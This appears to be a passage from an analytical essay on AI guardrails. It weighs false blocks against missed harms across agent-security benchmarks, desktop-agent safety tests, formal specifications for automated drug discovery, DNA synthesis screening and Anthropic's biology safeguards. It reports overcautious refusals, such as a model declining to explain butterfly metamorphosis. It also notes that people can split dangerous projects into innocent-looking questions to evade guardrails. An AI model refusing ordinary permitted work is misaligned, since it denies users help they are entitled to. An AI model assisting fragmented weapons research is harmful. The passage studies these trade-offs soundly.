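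StepGuard also provides evidence about the trade-off between false blocks and misses. After the first stage of training it blocked too much, so the researchers gave more weight to whichever class of action, safe or unsafe, it currently classified less accurately. Compared with the same training without this weighting, utility was 5.4 points higher on AgentDojo and 6.7 points higher on AgentDyn, while attack success was only 0.3 points higher on each. This is close to refinement, but the change looks more like ordinary loosening on a separate set of labelled examples, where false blocks fell from 24.7% to 21.6% and misses rose from 11.7% to 13.6%.

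### Refusing harmless requests

Zheng and colleagues cite earlier findings that safety training makes chatbots refuse harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones, which is an informal version of the false block. They also used AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful and harmless tasks for assistants, to test what happens when a guardrail has to judge the request itself. A lower score in the middle column means the assistant did less of the harmful work.

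| Guardrail | Score on harmful tasks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8 | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, a general model used as a guard | 14.0 | 67.3% |
| TS-Guard | 5.4 | 58.4% |
| StepGuard | 3.4 | 52.8% |
| ShieldAgent | 1.3 | 18.7% |

Each guardrail that allowed less harm also allowed less harmless work, as the sceptics would predict, but the size of the trade-off varies widely. Using Qwen3-4B instead of no guardrail reduces harm by nearly nine points and harmless work by fewer than four, whereas moving from StepGuard to ShieldAgent reduces harm by about two points and harmless work by 34.

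A filter can also make an assistant much less useful while preventing few additional attacks. *AutoDojo* reports that DeepSeek-v4-Pro already resisted more than 90% of AgentDojo's standard attacks. Adding the PIGuard filter reduced the attacks' success rate to zero, but it also cut utility from 89.5% to 54.4%. New attacks designed against the filter then succeeded 8.2% of the time.

Each side of the dispute can cite some of these results. Usefulness is easy to recover when a defence did not use available information, such as which file the user named or what the assistant has already done. When the guardrail has no information that distinguishes a harmless case from a harmful one, such as a genuine bill from a forged one, the operator must accept either blocking the harmless case or allowing the harmful one. The tests so far suggest that open-ended tasks contain more cases where no such information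 exists, or at least where nobody has yet found it.

### When the user's own request leads to harm

Security against injections is only one part of safety. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tests assistants that operate a desktop computer for a well-meaning user, with no attacker involved. It takes 40 ordinary tasks that an assistant could already complete and changes the computer's contents to make 45 riskier versions. In one, the user asks the assistant to clear their YouTube history, and the browser also holds history from other sites. Deleting the whole history is easiest, but it destroys records the user never mentioned. A program checks whether the assistant finished the task and whether it left everything else intact.

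A rule about who supplied an instruction would not help here, because every instruction came from the user.

OSGuard also contains 324 single actions that people labelled as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. A guardrail should block the last two kinds. The best guardrail, based on Gemini 3 Pro Preview, labelled 79.9% of the actions correctly. By my calculation from the published rates, it blocked two or three of the 80 allowed actions and let through about 24 of the other 244. But it correctly labelled at most one of the 27 unrelated or unsafe actions from the riskier tasks.

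That helps explain why the guardrail made so little difference to whole tasks. Without it, the assistant completed 28 of the 45 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With the guardrail, which could return a blocked action for revision up to twice, the assistant again completed 28 safely and 15 unsafely. The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe one, halted another unsafe run, and halted one run that had succeeded without it. It produced few false blocks, mainly because it rarely intervened where there was danger.

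Good results on one test also transferred poorly to another. DeAction, an earlier guardrail for computer use, was 84% accurate on its developers' own benchmark but 58% accurate on OSGuard's actions, where it detected only about a fifth of the unsafe ones.

Even perfect scores are limited evidence. Randori and Qwen3.7-plus resisted all 141 runs of the banking attacks that could have worked with the user's planned actions. But the runs were 47 distinct cases repeated three times each, and Garby and colleagues calculate that the result is compatible with a true resistance rate as low as 92.4%. Randori's proof covers far more situations than the test, but it applies only to plans without exceptions and only to the information flows its rules describe.

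The tasks in these benchmarks also tend to be easy to specify. To score a task automatically, its designers must know beforehand what the finished result looks like and which changes would count as damage. They can automatically check whether an assistant paid the right bill or deleted the wrong history, but not whether it gave good advice about a difficult letter, so the tests rarely include requests of that kind.

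## Scientific agents and results that nobody listed in advance

In scientific research, unlike in these benchmarks, the most valuable result is often one nobody could have described beforehand, so a specification has to permit it without naming it. Collman doubted that a specification could do this without also permitting unforeseen harms.

An AI agent might search for new antibiotics in an automated laboratory by proposing molecules, making small samples and testing them on bacteria. It might propose two molecules unlike anything chemists have made. One would be an excellent medicine and the other is a poison, but nobody knows this yet. Four kinds of specification treat the pair differently.

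| Specification | What a proof can show | The new medicine | The new poison | Where it relies on prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of approved compounds | The machine makes nothing off the list | Blocked | Blocked | When someone adds a compound |
| Ban on similarity to known hazards | No product closely matches a listed hazard | Permitted | Permitted | In assuming that dangerous molecules resemble known ones |
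| Bound on predicted toxicity | The estimate is below the limit | Blocked if the estimate is too uncertain | Permitted if the predictor misses the danger | For every molecule |
| Limits on the laboratory | Materials, quantities and exits stay within the rules | Made and tested, but not released | Made and tested, but not released | In judging containment, and again at release |

### Lists, resemblance and predicted toxicity

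The approved list rules out new molecules, but the agent can still discover useful combinations of approved ones. A thousand approved compounds form 499,500 pairs, and the agent might find two old drugs that work better together. But a board that approved each compound separately has not examined the pairs, and two safe compounds can react to form a dangerous one.

A rule that bans molecules similar to known poisons permits new poisons that are different enough from them. It also blocks useful molecules that resemble known poisons. For example, doctors prescribe warfarin to prevent blood clots, but it is also a rat poison, so a rule that compares new molecules with rat poisons could block attempts to improve on it.

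A bound on toxicity could in principle distinguish medicines from poisons. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest bounding the "pathological potency" of molecules from automated medical research. For DNA, they describe an agent that checks whether each sequence's risk of harmful uses stays below a conservative limit. Both proposals need a world model that links a molecule's structure to disease. They rank world models from level 0 to level 5. A neural network trained on past toxicity tests would be at level 1, a black-box simulator. A model derived from physics would be at level 4, but physics alone does not determine toxicity. They propose inferring the missing facts about human cells from data and allowing cautiously for any remaining uncertainty.

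This caution restricts new molecules the most. Suppose the predictor's errors, measured in powers of ten, follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 for familiar kinds of molecule and 1 for unfamiliar ones. For 99% confidence that the true toxicity is below the limit, the prediction must be about 15 times below it for a familiar molecule and about 210 times below it for an unfamiliar one. If the new medicine's predicted toxicity is 50 times below the limit, the specification blocks it, although a familiar molecule with the same prediction would pass. Even with these margins, if the agent makes 1,000 molecules that only just pass, about ten will exceed the limit.

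### Limits on the laboratory

The fourth specification describes the laboratory rather than the molecule. It might allow only certain starting materials, at most 10 milligrams of any product, and no living material except harmless test bacteria and human cells in dishes. Everything stays in a sealed room until people approve its release. The agent can then make the two new molecules and learn that both kill bacteria but only one kills human cells.

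Such limits are easier to prove because they concern equipment that engineers designed. A commenter on Dickson's post drew a similar distinction for software. A proof can show that a program does what its author wants. It is much harder to prove that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet through a series of innocent requests, because the proof would have to cover that server too. The commenter thought that proving a piece of DNA harmless was like the database problem, but much harder.

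The laboratory's designers still have to predict the worst that 10 milligrams of any product could do, since it might corrode a seal or explode. Living material needs a separate rule because a limit on quantity does little to contain something that can reproduce. The specification also blocks discoveries that require restricted materials, large quantities or tests on patients.

### What a DNA synthesiser can prove

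Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose building rules of this kind into machines. Their "provable contract" is secure hardware that checks a formal rule before a device acts. A DNA synthesiser might require a valid signature from an approving body, or refuse to make certain pathogens. If someone tampers with the device, it erases its cryptographic keys. A laboratory could destroy dangerous samples when it detects an intruder. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that attackers could trigger such protections to stop legitimate work. Another contract controls who may change the rules, for example by requiring a vote.

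A synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens is a modest goal, because the proof only has to cover the pathogens on a list. The paper also makes a much stronger demand, that AI systems synthesise only biochemical designs that are provably safe for humans. It argues that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. For this it cites Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms.

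This argument works for a computer whose design is completely known, because the axioms then describe everything it can do, but it fails for a new molecule. What biologists know about the body is compatible with many accounts of what the molecule would do there, and the lack of a proof of safety shows only that the molecule causes harm in at least one of those accounts. A rule that demands proof would therefore block a new medicine because of gaps in biology, even if the medicine is harmless.

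Tegmark and Omohundro compare their proposal with drug regulation, where a company must satisfy the authorities before it sells a drug. But companies satisfy them mainly with trials, which they can run only after making the drug. A machine that required a proof of safety for humans before making anything would never produce the first sample. A contract could instead require proof of containment when the machine makes the sample, and trial results before anyone sells the drug.

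Existing DNA screening is closer to the ban on similarity. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) describes SecureDNA, which compares short stretches of each order with those from known hazards. Both sides first disguise their sequences with a one-way transformation, so the check reveals a match without revealing the rest of the order or the list of hazards. Cryptography can help show that the comparison was done properly, but not that the list of hazards is complete.

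AI design tools make that second problem worse. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that these tools can produce sequences that do the same thing as a known hazard but look very different, so screening by similarity may not recognise them. The warning is based on how such screening works, not on a measured miss rate.

Even a low rate of false alarms can be a serious burden, because dangerous orders are so rare. Suppose that a million orders include ten dangerous ones, and that screening catches nine of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Reviewers must then check about 10,000 alarms, of which nine are real. SecureDNA reduces the burden with certificates that let authorised laboratories order hazardous DNA. A certificate shows that the customer is authorised, which can't be determined from the sequence. It does not help a legitimate researcher who has no certificate,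 and it would let through an authorised researcher who intended harm.

### Researchers blocked by biology safeguards

The biology safeguards on AI models face the same difficulty. Anthropic offers one model in two versions, the widely available Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) reports that in July 2026 users posted screenshots of Fable 5 declining to explain how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. A doctor posted that it would not list ten unanswered questions in cancer research. The model's notice described the safeguards as "intentionally broad" and said they might flag safe, routine work. Screenshots from annoyed users can't show how often this happens, but they show that the filter blocked questions that school textbooks answer.

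Anthropic revised the filter in August. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that the company had cut biology blocks by about 85%. Punto Informatico's *Fable 5* instead reports an 85% fall in blocks of *harmless* questions. A fall in all blocks could include dangerous questions that now get through. The company rewrote the filter's rules, consulted experts and updated its training data. These changes sound like refinement, but under either description we would need the miss rate to tell whether Anthropic refined the filter or merely loosened it.

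A reduction of this size can matter a lot over a long project. If the old filter blocked 20% of a researcher's harmless questions and the new one blocks 3%, the chance of asking 30 harmless questions without being blocked rises from about 0.1% to 40%, assuming each block is independent of the others.

But the improvement mainly helps people with familiar needs. Punto Informatico mentions patients interpreting laboratory results, students learning biology and clinicians doing routine work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a less capable model, Opus 5, so the agent that searches for antibiotics would face restrictions on much of its work. When Opus 5 does answer a request that was blocked by mistake, the user loses only the difference in capability between the two models.

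Anthropic's experience also shows why it is hard to relax restrictions on these subjects. In September 2026 it disclosed five cases in which researchers had used Claude for work that could have supported biological weapons. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) explains that legitimate work on vaccines and treatments often uses the same methods as harmful work. In one case, a researcher wanted help with a grant proposal to modify a mosquito-borne virus. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic could not determine whether the intentions behind it were benign.

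Anthropic closed the accounts because the researchers had combined sensitive work with attempts to hide their location or purpose. Like SecureDNA's certificates, this approach uses facts about the person to resolve what the request leaves unclear. Those facts are less reliable than a certificate, since a harmless scientist in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve also has a reason to hide their location. Nobody may ever learn whether a particular closure was a false block, so Anthropic can't easily calculate its error rate for the cases that matter most. Anthropic also made these decisions voluntarily, and Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that no legal guardrails protect against such use.

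### From correctness to consistency

Better safeguards would not provide the missing knowledge about new molecules. In her thesis for ARIA's programme, Ammann lists scientific modelling in fields such as epidemiology, climate and ecology as a possible application of formal methods. She suggests that because these fields have mixed evidence and uncertain causes, verification there may have to shift its target "from correctness to consistency". The aim would be to make models easier to audit and combine, not to certify autonomous systems.

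A proof of correctness shows that a system meets its specification under the world model. A proof of consistency can be understood as showing only that a model's assumptions do not contradict one another or the data. Checking for consistency can still catch real mistakes. For example, if a drug model puts the time a patient's body takes to remove half the dose at 4 hours in one part and 12 hours in another, a checker can find the conflict without any information about which figure is right.

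However, two models can both be consistent with the data and still make different predictions. Suppose every known poison in a family of molecules has two chemical features, X and Y, and every harmless member has neither. In one model X causes the harm, and in the other Y does. Both fit all the data, so both pass the consistency check. If the agent's new molecule has Y but not X, the first model predicts that it is safe and the second that it is poisonous. Passing the check therefore doesn't show whether the molecule would harm someone who took it.

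Designers can recover some assurance by permitting a molecule only if every consistent model in a stated set predicts that it is safe. The prediction is correct as long as the true model is in the set. This rule would block the molecule with Y until an experiment showed which feature causes the harm. The disagreement between the models shows which experiment to run. If the laboratory's rules allow it, the agent can make a small sample and test it on human cells.

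### Separating hypotheses from experiments

Some researchers hope to avoid much of this difficulty by letting an AI system think freely and checking only its actions. The hypothesis that Y rather than X causes the harm can't hurt anyone while it stays inside a computer. On this view, the system can consider any hypothesis, and a specification applies only when someone wants to make the molecule.

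Scientist AI, the design behind the guardrail that limits a rise in the log-odds of harm, takes a similar approach. Bengio and colleagues list generating hypotheses among the uses of its Predictor, which is meant to have no goals. A component called the Explainer proposes statements that might account for the data, the Predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true, and separate software decides what to do with the estimates. The training data record a published theory only as somebody's claim, so the Predictor can assign a high probability to an unpopular hypothesis if the observations support it.

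This allows more novelty than any of the four specifications for molecules, because no list or toxicity limit restricts which hypotheses the system may consider. But Bengio and colleagues count releasing an answer as an action, and they do not assume that the answer is harmless once it leaves the system.

The grant proposal shows why they are right to do so. The researcher asked Claude only for text, and Anthropic still considered the help potentially dangerous. Published information therefore needs its own specification, and, as with medical advice, the harm depends on who receives it. People can also divide a dangerous project into dozens of innocent-looking questions, as Tom's Guide notes. A guardrail that checks each answer separately may miss the project, while one that checks a researcher's whole history must store it and may flag harmless combinations. Hatfield-Dodds's objection in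 *Formal Verification is Overrated* applies here too, since anyone can connect a question-answering system to laboratory equipment.

Experiments still need permission, and something has to choose which ones to run. Suppose the Predictor generates 10,000 hypotheses a day and the laboratory can test 20. Software that picks the 20 most informative experiments is a planner with a goal, even if the Predictor has none, so the Scientist AI theorem doesn't cover it. Limits on the laboratory can still hold regardless of what the planner chooses, if separate equipment enforces them. The separation between thought and action is therefore most useful when the hypotheses also stay inside the sealed laboratory, because the agent can then pursue ideas that would be dangerous to publish.

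People eventually have to decide what may leave the laboratory. Suppose it finds 200 promising molecules a year and its reviewers have time to examine 12. They could use the toxicity predictor to decide which to examine first. A mistake at that stage would usually delay a medicine rather than poison a patient. But if they rank the molecules by the predictor's confidence that they are safe, the least familiar ones will tend to be reviewed last.
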